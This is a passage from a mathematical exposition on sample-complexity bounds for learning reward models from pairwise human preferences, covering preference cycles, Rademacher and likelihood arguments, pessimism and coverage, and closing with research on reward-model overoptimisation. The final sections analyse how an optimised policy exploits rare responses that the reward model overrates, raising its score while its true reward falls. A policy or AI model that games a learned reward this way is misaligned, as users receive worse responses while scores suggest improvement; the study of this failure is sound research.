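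### When no reward fits the choices

Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, there may be no true margins to recover. The excess loss over the best possible predictor is still an average KL divergence, so minimizing the loss means finding the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones by that measure. Pukdee and colleagues describe this as a projection onto the Bradley–Terry family.

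For linear rewards with θ in a ball, the inequality with 2κ survives if we measure margin errors from the best scores in the class. Moving from the best parameter towards any other allowed parameter can't initially lower the loss, and the curvature does the rest. (Pukdee and colleagues add a misspecification term that doesn't shrink with more data. It is unnecessary for linear rewards.)

If each response has its own score, setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the best scores make each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Two populations with different preferences therefore produce the same scores if they make the same comparisons and each response wins as often in one population as in the other.

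Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, and make all three comparisons equally often. Every response wins half its comparisons, so the best scores are equal. Equal scores give a loss of log 2 = 0.693, whereas predicting the 70% figures directly gives 0.611. The difference of 0.082 remains at any sample size, and is about as large as the limit on excess loss for ten million comparisons in the running example.

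Equal scores predict 50% of these choices correctly, but scores that rank A first, B second and C third would predict 56.7%, because they match two of the three majorities. Minimising the log loss therefore doesn't always give the most accurate scores.

In a 70% cycle, some individuals must be choosing inconsistently, because pooling people with consistent rankings can't produce a cycle this strong. One ranking can satisfy at most two of the three preferences, so the three percentages can't add up to more than 200. Three equal groups with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB reach that limit, with 66.7% for each preference. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a 66.7% cycle as its example, and it leaves an excess loss of 0.057.

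The fit can go wrong even when the majorities form a consistent order. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which people prefer A to B and A to C about 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. Every majority agrees with the order A, B, C. But if people make all three comparisons equally often, A wins about 60% of its comparisons and B wins about 64%, so the best-fitting scores put B first. If they compared A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, A would come first.

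Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result by adding cycles to simulated preferences without changing how often each response won. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the error in the fitted reward fell from 0.25 to 0.07 with the cycles and from 0.24 to 0.10 without them. The average error in predicted probabilities fell only to 6.6 percentage points with the cycles, compared with 2.8 points without them. The model was learning the same reward in both cases, but that reward described the simulated preferences less accurately when they contained cycles.

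Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences are from any Bradley–Terry model. For three responses A, B and C, they add the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. This sum is zero if the log-odds are score differences. The *triangle-curl* is the average of this sum squared over random triples, and it is zero exactly when some reward fits all the preferences. In the 70% cycle, each log-odds is log(7/3) = 0.847, so the sum is 2.54. For comparisons between different responses, their theorem gives bounds of 0.032 and 0.090 on the unavoidable excess loss, whose exact value is 0.082.

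For neural networks with clipped scores, their full bound is

excess loss ≤ approximation error + triangle-curl/24 + estimation error.

The estimation error is twice the uniform deviation. The triangle-curl is a property of the preferences, so a larger network or more data doesn't change it. Some methods can represent cycles, but *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that they effectively abandon reward modelling.

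We have little evidence of how large the triangle-curl is in practice. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that when labellers' rankings are random, the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But a few cycles among many responses may add little to the average loss. With only three responses, about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings produce a cycle. Xing found a cyclic component larger than sampling noise in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

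Dong and colleagues argue that richer features can make the problem worse. They divide the excess loss into two parts, one from information lost when features fail to distinguish responses and the other from the remaining conflict between the preferences and any scalar reward. Richer features reduce the first part but can expose more cycles in the preferences. But with unlimited data, adding features can't raise the lowest achievable total, because the reward can ignore the extra features. In experiments with joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. The increase beyond that number probably comes from the fitting procedure, not from the cycles.

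### What the learned score measures

Even a perfect Bradley–Terry fit can reflect how engineers built the dataset. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model fits exactly if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently of each other. A response's score is then a constant plus the logarithm of how many times more likely it is as a chosen response than as a rejected one.

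Engineers often generate N responses, ask a judge to pick the best, and pair it with a worse one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses this practice. If the rejected response is a separate random draw, the learned scores rank responses in the judge's order, but the gaps between scores depend on N. When no single response is common, the paper's formula gives a margin of (N − 1) log 2 between the best response and a median one. With the same responses and the same judge, this margin is 2.1 for N = 4 and 10.4 for N = 16.

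In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same N candidates. If the judge is consistent, the better response then wins every comparison, so larger margins always reduce the loss and no finite scores minimise it. The size of the learned margins depends on the limit that the engineers or the training procedure impose.

Human attention creates another ambiguity. Xing points out that choices can be near 50–50 either because the responses are about equally good or because people easily miss an important difference, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. A consistent bias towards concise answers can also fit the model perfectly and become part of the score. Xing proves that choice probabilities alone can't separate the value people would assign on reflection from their attention and default tendencies,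 so more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

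## Is there a sharper argument than a single net?

A sharper proof can show that far fewer comparisons are enough to fit a reward model, though it can't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. For the linear reward model with 4,096 parameters, the single-net argument gives a bound of 0.70 on the uniform deviation with 100,000 comparisons, and needs about 6.7 million to bring the bound down to 0.1. These numbers are large mostly because of the proof technique. Under the same assumptions, another argument gives a bound of 0.021 with 100,000 comparisons.

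### Chaining: nets at many scales

The single-net argument uses a loose bound between net points. Let G(θ) be the gap L̂(θ) − L(θ). If θ lies within δ of a net point θ', the Lipschitz step bounds the change in G between them by 2Λδ. The change could be that large only if nearly every comparison shifted the gap in the same direction. But the change is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so by Hoeffding's inequality its typical size is at most about Λδ/√n.

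Chaining uses this fact at every scale. It takes a series of nets, each with half the radius of the one before, and reaches θ through them in shorter and shorter steps:

G(θ) = G(π₀) + [G(π₁) − G(π₀)] + [G(π₂) − G(π₁)] + …

Here π_k is a point of the k-th net, whose radius is δ_k. There are at most N(δ_k) different steps from the previous net to this one, each of length at most δ_(k−1). The expected largest change at this level is therefore at most Λδ_(k−1) √(2 log N(δ_k)/n). Finer nets have many more points, but √(log N) grows slowly while the steps halve in length, so the sum over all levels is finite.

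If the chain starts from a single point at the centre of the ball, replacing the sum by an integral gives a version of *Dudley's entropy integral*, named after the mathematician Richard Dudley:

expected largest value of G ≤ (4√2 Λ/√n) ∫ √(log N(δ)) dδ, with δ running from 0 to B/2.

For a ball in d dimensions, log N(δ) is at most d log(1 + 2B/δ), and the integral of its square root is finite. The bound is then of order ΛB√(d/n). The single-net bound scaled as √(d log n/n), so chaining removes the log n factor.

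Chaining gains little in the running example. Starting from the centre gives a bound of 1.7 for 100,000 comparisons, which is worse than the single net because the first few steps are long. A better approach starts from a net of radius 0.025, applies Hoeffding's inequality there as before, and chains only from that net inwards. This gives 0.68 for 100,000 comparisons and 0.068 for ten million, compared with 0.69 and 0.083 for a single net with a well-chosen radius. Chaining doesn't remove the factor √d, which was responsible for most of the bound.

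### Rademacher complexity

The *Rademacher complexity* of a class of models measures how well the class can fit pure noise. Attach a random sign s_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability, to each comparison z_i. The complexity is

ℛ = E[ largest value over θ of (1/n) Σ s_i ℓ_θ(z_i) ].

*Symmetrisation* bounds the expected uniform deviation by introducing a second sample of n comparisons from the same distribution. The population loss is the expected average loss on that sample, so it is enough to bound the difference between the two samples' averages. Swapping the i-th comparisons of the two samples leaves their joint distribution unchanged but flips the sign of the i-th difference. We can therefore insert random signs, and the expected largest value of L − L̂ is at most 2ℛ. *McDiarmid's inequality* then turns this into a high-probability bound, requiring only that replacing one comparison changes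 the largest gap by at most M/n.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses this method to prove an error bound for reward models with bounded rewards. Pukdee and colleagues also use it, instead of a net, to bound the excess loss.

The loss is awkward to work with inside ℛ, and the *contraction lemma* removes it. If the loss is 1-Lipschitz in the margin, ℛ is no larger than the same quantity with margins in place of losses. To see why, fix every sign except the first and average over that one. The result is half of the largest value, over pairs θ and θ', of

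T(θ) + f(u(θ)) + T(θ') − f(u(θ')),

where u is the margin on the first comparison, f is the loss and T collects all the other terms. Since f is 1-Lipschitz, the two f terms together contribute at most |u(θ) − u(θ')|. Swapping θ and θ' leaves the rest unchanged, so we can drop the absolute value. What remains is the original average with f(u) replaced by u. Repeating this for each comparison proves the lemma.

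*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses a separate Lipschitz constant for each comparison. Its loss has a slope of at most 1/m on a comparison with target margin m, so comparisons with larger target margins add less to the complexity.

For linear rewards, the rest is a short calculation. Let x_i be the feature difference φ(x, y) − φ(x, y') on comparison i, which has length at most 2. The largest value of ⟨θ, (1/n) Σ s_i x_i⟩ over all θ of length at most 1 is simply the length of the vector (1/n) Σ s_i x_i. When we expand its squared length and average over the signs, the cross terms cancel, leaving (1/n²) Σ ‖x_i‖², which is at most 4/n. The complexity is therefore at most 2/√n. With n = 100,000, M = 2 and η = 0.05, the two parts of the bound are

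- symmetrisation and contraction: 2 × 2/√100,000 = 0.0126
- McDiarmid's inequality: 2 × √(log 40/200,000) = 0.0086

and they add up to 0.021. (With the looser constants in the proof of Pukdee and colleagues, the total is 0.051.)

This bound doesn't depend on the number of features, 4,096. The net bound did, because the net had to distinguish parameters in every direction of the feature space, and each direction added to the bound. Here, the noise from a given sample is a single vector of length about 2/√n, so its inner product with a θ of length 1 is at most about 2/√n, reached when θ points along it. The same bound would hold with a million features, or with infinitely many, where no finite net exists.

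This changes several earlier conclusions. Adding Hoeffding's inequality at θ* limits the excess loss to 0.030 for 100,000 comparisons. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward in the class, about 520,000 comparisons guarantee a root-mean-square margin error of at most 0.5, compared with about 500 million using the single net. Guaranteeing accuracy within ten percentage points of the best possible takes 3.6 million comparisons instead of nearly 4 billion. The bound is also useful at realistic margins. If θ can have length up to 5, so that margins reach 10, the uniform deviation is at most 0.12 for 75,815 comparisons, the size of the largest dataset that Chang and colleagues considered.

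However, the bound grows in proportion to the longest allowed θ and the longest feature difference. The running example fixes the feature length at 1. If each of the 4,096 features typically had size 1 instead, the feature vector would have length 64, and with the same limit on θ the bound would be 64 times larger, or 1.4. The bound would then depend on dimension through the feature length. But the complexity depends on the lengths that actually occur in the data, which engineers can measure. If two responses to the same prompt usually have features only 0.5 apart, the first part of the bound falls from 0.0126 to 0.0032.

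### Likelihood arguments and brackets

Chaining and Rademacher complexity both bound the uniform deviation, which can't shrink faster than 1/√n because even a single fixed parameter has sampling error of that order. The excess loss can shrink faster. If a model's margins are wrong by about e, its population loss exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to e². The noise in the difference between its empirical loss and that of the true reward is only of order e/√n, because the two have similar losses on every comparison. The wrong model can have the lower empirical loss only if this noise is at least as large as the excess, so e is at most of order 1/√n and the excess loss is at most of order 1/n. A uniform bound doesn't give this faster rate because it allows for the same amount of noise at every parameter.

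Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get this faster rate from the likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the observed choices. They replace the net with *brackets*. An ε-bracket is a pair of functions that bound a model's preference probabilities from below and above for every comparison, with a total width of at most ε across the two choices. The bracketing number N_br(ε) is the smallest number of brackets needed to enclose every model in the class. The upper function f in a bracket needn't be a probability distribution, since its values for the two choices can add up to as much as 1 + ε.

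Assume that the true reward is in the class, and let P* be its preference probabilities. Take brackets of width 1/n and fix one upper bracket f. On a single comparison, the expected value of √(f/P*) over the person's choice is the sum of √(f P*) over the two possible choices. Expanding a square shows that this sum is at most

1 + 1/(2n) − h, where h = ½ Σ (√f − √P*)².

The quantity h is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The choices are independent, so the product of √(f/P*) over all n comparisons has an expected value of at most exp(½ − H), where H is the sum of the n values of h. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds exp(½ − H)/η with probability at most η. A union bound over the brackets then gives, with probability at least 1 − η,

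product ≤ N_br(1/n) exp(½ − H)/η for every bracket at once.

Now consider the fitted model. It assigns the observed choices at least as high a likelihood as the true reward does, because it maximises the likelihood. Its upper bracket is higher still, so the product for that bracket is at least 1. Rearranging gives H ≤ log(N_br(1/n)/η) + ½. For two choices, the squared difference in probability is at most 2h, apart from a small correction for the width of the bracket. So

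**sum of squared errors in preference probabilities ≤ C log(N_br(1/n)/η),**

with C only slightly above 2. The right-hand side barely grows with n, so the *average* squared error is of order log(N_br)/n. If the compared pairs are independent draws, averaging over them as well in the first step gives the same bound for new comparisons. (Zhan and colleagues use the ratio f/P* without the square root to show that no model's log-likelihood can beat the true reward's by much, and take the bound on squared errors from earlier work.)

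The sharper argument still uses a union bound and a net. For linear rewards with features of length at most R and parameters of length at most B, Zhan and colleagues prove that log N_br(ε) is at most of order d log(BR/ε). Their proof covers the parameter ball with an ordinary net, then adds and subtracts ε/4 around each net point's preference probabilities. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes a finite set of candidate models for simplicity and notes that covering numbers extend the analysis to infinite sets. Each comparison in its online algorithm depends on earlier ones, but the exponential-moment step still works if we apply it to each factor conditional on the past.

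In the running example, the logarithm of the bracketing number is at most 4,096 × log(1 + 4n). With 100,000 comparisons, the bound on the average squared error is 1.06, which is useless because no two allowed probabilities differ by more than 0.76. With ten million comparisons, the bound is 0.014, or a root-mean-square error of 12 percentage points, while the Rademacher bound limits the error to 3.9 points. Despite its faster rate, the new bound is tighter than the Rademacher bound only beyond about 1.5 billion comparisons, because it includes a factor of d. With ten parameters instead of 4,096, it would be tighter from about 1,500 comparisons.

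The likelihood argument requires the choices to follow P*, since otherwise the expected value of √(f/P*) is not the sum of √(f P*). *Online Knowledge Distillation with Reward Guidance* (Jia, 2025) applies the bracketing bound to training a small language model to imitate a larger one, assuming a linear, bounded reward that lies in the class. But the online version of the algorithm records every new comparison as a win for the larger model's response. A bounded reward never gives a response a 100% chance of winning, so those labels don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the likelihood argument doesn't cover them.

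The faster rate doesn't strictly require a likelihood. *Localisation*, which statisticians developed from about 2000, bounds the noise only among models whose excess loss is at most r. If that noise is at most a√r + c, the fitted model's excess loss r satisfies r ≤ a√r + c, and so r ≤ a² + 2c. The a² term is of order 1/n rather than 1/√n.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, use localisation for numerical ratings of several responses to each prompt, fitting differences in ratings with the squared loss. For a finite class, their bound has one term that shrinks with the number of prompts and another that shrinks with the total number of ratings. For example, with 1,000 candidate models, scores and ratings between −1 and 1, a noise variance of 0.25, and 10,000 prompts with four responses each, the average squared error after subtracting each prompt's mean is at most 0.028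 with 95% probability. The prompt term accounts for nearly three-quarters of that bound. For linear rewards with enough prompts, the leading term is proportional to d divided by the total number of ratings. The method also works when the model omits effects that raise all the ratings for a prompt equally, because these cancel in the differences.

### Using convexity directly

For linear rewards, the log loss is a convex function of θ, and Zhu and colleagues use this to avoid covering the parameter set at all. Their Lemma 3.1 bounds the parameter error Δ = θ̂ − θ*, where θ* is the true parameter. It measures Δ in the data-weighted norm

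‖Δ‖_Σ = √( (1/n) Σ ⟨Δ, x_i⟩² ),

the root-mean-square margin error on the collected comparisons.

The curvature constant κ from before gives a lower bound on how fast the empirical loss rises away from θ*. Moving by Δ changes it by at least ⟨g, Δ⟩ + ‖Δ‖_Σ²/(2κ), where g is the gradient of the empirical loss at θ*. But θ̂ minimises the empirical loss, so the actual change is zero or negative. Therefore

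‖Δ‖_Σ²/(2κ) ≤ −⟨g, Δ⟩ ≤ ‖g‖ ‖Δ‖_Σ, and so ‖Δ‖_Σ ≤ 2κ‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is the size of the gradient in the matching dual norm.

The only random quantity left is g, the gradient at θ*. Because θ* doesn't depend on the data, no uniform bound is needed. Each comparison contributes its feature difference multiplied by the gap between the person's choice and its true probability. These contributions have mean zero, and the expected value of ‖g‖² is at most d/(4n). A concentration inequality for sums of this kind shows that ‖g‖² is unlikely to be much larger. The resulting bound on ‖Δ‖_Σ is of order κ√((d + log(1/η))/n). Zhu and colleagues note that it improves on the logarithmic factors in earlier results because it needs no union bound.

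When the compared pairs don't cover every direction of feature space, the dual norm can be infinite. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to the data's covariance matrix, which adds λB² under the square root. They suggest a λ that shrinks like 1/n, so the rate stays the same.

The constant in Lemma 3.1 contains a misprint. If features have length at most L and parameters at most B, each score lies between −LB and LB, so a margin, the difference between two scores, can reach 2LB. The lemma gives the curvature as 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)), but its proof uses 2LB in place of LB, as does Theorem 4.2 in the same paper, for rankings split into pairs. The sample size that Zhan and colleagues quote from this work also matches the larger exponent, since it contains a factor exp(4BR), where their R is the feature length L. The printed version makes the error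 bound 1.9 times too small in the running example and about 146 times too small with scores up to 5.

With the correct constant, the bound on the margin error is 2.0 for 100,000 comparisons and 0.20 for 10 million. It becomes tighter than the Rademacher bound at about 5 million comparisons.

The method does not extend well to neural networks. Zhu and colleagues allow nonlinear rewards in an appendix, where α₂ bounds the second derivatives of the score. Their bound then includes a term that does not shrink as n grows, and they leave open how to remove that term. In the running example, even α₂ = 0.01 would leave a floor of 0.32 on the error, up to an unspecified constant. The likelihood argument has no such floor because it compares preference probabilities instead of parameters. It still assumes that training finds the model with the highest likelihood.

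### Which argument to use

The table shows the bound that each argument gives, with 95% probability, on the root-mean-square margin error in the running example. The first three arguments bound the excess loss, and converting those bounds to margin errors assumes that the true reward is in the class. As before, a bound above 2 is no better than having no data.

| Argument | Order of the main bound | Needs the true reward in the class | Needs convexity | Margin error, n = 100,000 | Margin error, n = 10,000,000 |
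|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single net | Deviation √(d log n/n) | No | No | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Chaining | Deviation √(d/n) | No | No | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Rademacher complexity | Deviation 1/√n, times the lengths of θ and the features | No | No | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Likelihood with brackets | Squared probability error d log n/n | Yes | No | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| Direct convexity | Squared margin error d/n | Yes | Yes | 2.0 | 0.20 |

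All five arguments need bounded margins to limit errors in the reward, though the likelihood argument can limit errors in preference probabilities even when the log loss is unbounded. If margins can reach 10, none of the five gives a useful bound on margin errors, even with ten million comparisons. The Rademacher argument still limits the excess loss to 0.015 in that case, so it guarantees good predictions on comparisons like those in the dataset.

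There is little reason to use a single net for a linear reward fitted to independent comparisons, because a Rademacher complexity argument gives a far better bound without stronger assumptions. If the Bradley–Terry model is credible and comparisons are plentiful, an argument that uses convexity gives a slightly better bound still.

A single net is still sensible when there are few parameters. For the attentiveness of a single user in *Users as Annotators*, the net gives a bound of 0.31 from 50 comparisons. Rademacher complexity gives almost the same bound, 0.305, because nearly all of the error is sampling error that neither method can reduce.

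The net is also easier to adapt to dependent data. Symmetrisation swaps comparisons between two samples, which isn't valid when each comparison depends on earlier ones. Sequential versions exist, but they replace the list of comparisons with a tree of possible histories and are harder to calculate. With a net, only the inequality applied at each point has to change. A net also doesn't require people to follow the Bradley–Terry model or the loss to be convex, so it can handle an unusual loss whose complexity nobody has worked out. The lost logarithm and poor constants don't matter when the aim is only to show that a polynomial number of comparisons is enough.

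## Does the guarantee survive when a policy is optimised against the reward?

Every bound so far limits the reward model's average error over the kinds of comparison in the dataset. But reinforcement learning pushes the language model (the *policy*) towards whichever responses score highest. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. If the response is rare in the dataset, that mistake hardly affects the average.

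### A rare response with too high a score

Suppose, for some prompt, almost every response the original model writes has a true reward of 0, and the reward model correctly scores it 0. One bad response has a true reward of −1 but a score of 1. The original model writes it 0.05% of the time, so it appears in about 0.1% of comparisons. In those comparisons people choose it 27% of the time, while the reward model predicts 73%. The KL divergence between the actual and predicted choice probabilities is 0.462, so the excess loss over all comparisons is only 0.00046.

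A policy that always gives the highest-scoring response gives the bad one every time, and its true reward falls from 0 to −1. Ruling this out requires a bound on the excess loss below 0.00046. For the linear reward model with 100,000 comparisons, the best bound was 0.030, which is 65 times too large. Getting it low enough would take more than 400 million comparisons.

The damage depends on how hard the policy searches. A simple way to search is *best-of-n*, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score:

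| Selection method | Probability of the bad response |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.05% |
| Best of 16 | 0.8% |
| Best of 1,000 | 39% |
| Best of 10,000 | 99% |

The regret (the true reward lost) can't exceed the error in the margin between the policy's choice and the best response. If comparisons of those two responses make up a share q of the dataset, the regret is at most √(mean squared margin error / q). For a short, fixed list of responses, enough data makes the bound small. But for any fixed positive error, the bound becomes useless when q is small enough, and most possible texts never appear in a dataset.

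*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites earlier discussions of this shift between the data and the policy, including *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025).

A reward model is more likely to make this mistake when there are many bad responses, each of them rare. Suppose the model has a separate score for each response. The single bad response would appear in about 100 of 100,000 comparisons, and the model would almost certainly learn that it is bad. But if 1,000 equally bad responses appear in one comparison each, about 270 of them win, and the policy needs to find only one of those.

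### A failure at every sample size

Zhu and colleagues formalise this in Theorem 3.9, which uses a linear reward, a single prompt and four responses. The true parameter is θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, and one is between a₂ and a₃.

| Response | Features | True reward | Typical score after an unlucky comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
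| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The many comparisons of a₁ with a₂ determine only the second entry of θ. The first entry depends on the single comparison of a₂ with a₃, which a₂ wins with probability σ(−1) = 0.27 even though a₃ is better. If a₂ wins, raising the first entry always lowers the loss, and only the limit on the length of θ bounds that entry. Once the first entry is positive, a₁ outscores a₄ and a₂ outscores a₃, so the policy chooses a₁ or a₂, and its true reward is at least 1 lower than that of a₄.

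Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their proof covers only n above 500, but the bound also holds for smaller n and is conservative. After an unlucky comparison, the first entry is positive unless a₁ also beats a₂ so often that the length limit forces a trade-off. The chance of that is at most about 2%, so the expected regret is at least 0.26 for every n.

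The reward model predicts choices almost perfectly here, with an excess loss of about 0.64/n on comparisons in these proportions. The proportions change with n because the dataset never contains more than one comparison of a₂ with a₃. If such comparisons made up a fixed share of the data, their number would grow with n and the mistake would eventually disappear. The theorem shows that we can infer little about regret from n alone when some comparisons stay rare.

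### Pessimism

Write J(π) for the average true reward of policy π and Ĵ(π) for its average score. If π* is the best policy and π̂ is the one that training chooses, the algebra that gave the excess loss now gives

regret = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because π̂ has the highest average score. The bracket for π* measures how much the scores underrate one fixed policy, so it is small if the data cover that policy. The bracket for π̂ measures how much the scores overrate a policy that was selected for its high scores. Bounding it in the same way would require data that cover every policy training could produce.

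*Pessimism* removes the need for this. It replaces each policy's average score with the lowest value plausible given the data, then chooses the policy with the highest such value. If the true reward is among the plausible ones, a policy's pessimistic value is never higher than its true value, so the bracket for π̂ is zero or negative too.

For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues use the parameter error bound from their convexity argument. Let f be that bound, so that with high probability the true parameter lies within f of θ̂ in the data-weighted norm. For a single prompt, the pessimistic score of a response with features φ is

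⟨θ̂, φ − v⟩ − f ‖φ − v‖*,

where ‖·‖* is the matching dual norm, which is large in directions that the comparisons rarely test. The vector v is a fixed reference point. It is needed because comparisons determine only differences between scores, and without it the penalty could be huge even for well-tested responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

In the four-response example, we set v to the features of a₃. At 95% confidence, f is about 18/√n, so the penalty is about 18 for a₁ and a₂ but only 18/√n for a₄. The scores of a₁ and a₂ are far below 18, so the pessimistic policy never chooses them and avoids the disaster. But it is slow to accept the small improvement from a₃ to a₄. It chooses a₃, with a regret of 0.1, until n reaches about 30,000, and then switches to a₄.

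Theorem 3.2 gives the general guarantee that, with the constants written out, the regret is at most 2f times ‖E[φ(x, π*(x))] − v‖*, the dual norm of the difference between the best policy's average features and v. This norm measures *coverage*, meaning how well the comparisons represent the best policy's responses. Only the best policy has to be covered. Theorem 3.10 shows that if this norm can be as large as Λ, every method has a regret of at least order Λ√(d/n) on some problem, so the dependence on coverage, dimension and sample size can't be improved.

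For the linear reward model with 4,096 parameters and ten million comparisons, f was 0.20, so the regret is at most 0.40 times the coverage norm. True rewards lie between −1 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 2, and the guarantee adds no information once the norm reaches 5.

### Coverage beyond linear rewards

Zhan and colleagues extend pessimism to any class of bounded reward models that contains the true reward. People compare whole *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions. For a language model, a trajectory is a complete response and each action is a token. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, has three steps:

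1. Find the reward model with the highest likelihood.
2. Keep every reward model in the class whose log-likelihood is within a fixed amount ζ of the highest.
3. Choose the policy whose worst-case advantage over a reference distribution of responses, across all the reward models kept, is largest.

Subtracting the reference reward in the last step has the same purpose as v above. The recommended reference distribution is the one that supplied one side of the comparisons.

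The coverage coefficient C compares two errors for each reward model r in the class. The numerator is the average amount by which r underrates a target policy's responses relative to the reference responses. The denominator is the root-mean-square margin error of r on the collected comparisons. C is the largest value of this ratio, or zero if the ratio is never positive. Theorem 1 then says that, with probability at least 1 − η, the regret relative to the target policy is at most

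C κ √( c log(N_br(1/n)/η) / n ),

where c is an unspecified constant.

The square-root term comes from the bracketing likelihood argument and bounds the error in preference probabilities for every reward model the algorithm keeps. The curvature constant κ converts this into a bound on the error in margins, and C converts the margin error on the dataset into a margin error under the target policy. Pessimism removes the term for how well the data cover the learned policy.

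If the target policy is the reference distribution itself, C is zero, so the learned policy is at least as good as the reference whenever the true reward is among those kept. For other targets, if the reference is the distribution of one of the two compared responses, C is at most √C_tr, where C_tr is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under the distribution of the other compared response. For example, if the target always gives a response that has probability 1% under that other distribution, C_tr is 100 and C is at most 10. C can be much smaller than √C_tr when the reward class is restricted, because a model such as a linear one can learn about one response from comparisons of others.

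The worst-case search in step 3 is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest a version for neural networks that replaces the likelihood limit with a penalty and alternates gradient steps on the policy and the reward, but the theorem doesn't cover this version.

### Why whole responses have to be covered

The probability ratio for a whole response can be enormous. Suppose a response has 100 tokens and, independently at each one, the data contain the target's choice half the time. The ratio for each token is 2, but the ratio for the full response is 2^100, about 10^30. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which observes a reward at every step, often needs only the ratios for single steps.

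Theorem 2 of Zhan and colleagues shows that step-by-step coverage isn't enough when people judge only whole responses. In a version of its construction, the data consists of two-sentence emails. Half have a polite opening and a curt ending, and the other half have a curt opening and a polite ending, so each kind of sentence appears half the time in each position. Suppose people either value every polite sentence at 1 and every curt one at 0, or the reverse. Every email in the data is worth 1 in both cases, so either email in a comparison is equally likely to be preferred, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases.

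The best email is worth 2, and is entirely polite in one case and entirely curt in the other. Any policy's regrets in the two cases add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more. Comparing individual sentences could show which case holds. Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for step-level comparisons that needs weaker coverage, but it assumes that people judge each step by how well the response could be completed from there.

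Theorem 3 shows that even when whole responses are covered, the regret must grow with C_tr. Its construction uses a response that makes up a fraction 1/C_tr of the data and is either slightly better or slightly worse than the alternatives. Only about 2n/C_tr comparisons are informative, so no method can reliably detect a difference in reward much smaller than √(C_tr/n). For large n, the resulting lower bound on regret matches Theorem 1's dependence on C_tr and n, apart from logarithms.

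### Overoptimisation in trained models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they held out 10% for testing. They trained *proxy* reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised policies against the proxies.

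As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original policies. Two formulas described the gain in gold reward:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance.

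If the score were just the true reward plus independent noise of the kinds Gao and colleagues consider, choosing higher scores would still raise the true reward, though by less than the scores suggest. The fall in true reward therefore implies another kind of error, such as larger mistakes in the regions that the policy moves into.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic.

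Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the number of comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They argue that the achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL limit.

In their model, each response's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within K of one that ignores rewards can gain at most σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, only a fraction p of them suit any given prompt, and the learner can do no better than choose the best of those. The best of m independent normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average, so the gain is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). One construction achieves a gain of this order.

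These gains are slow. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37% when p = 1.

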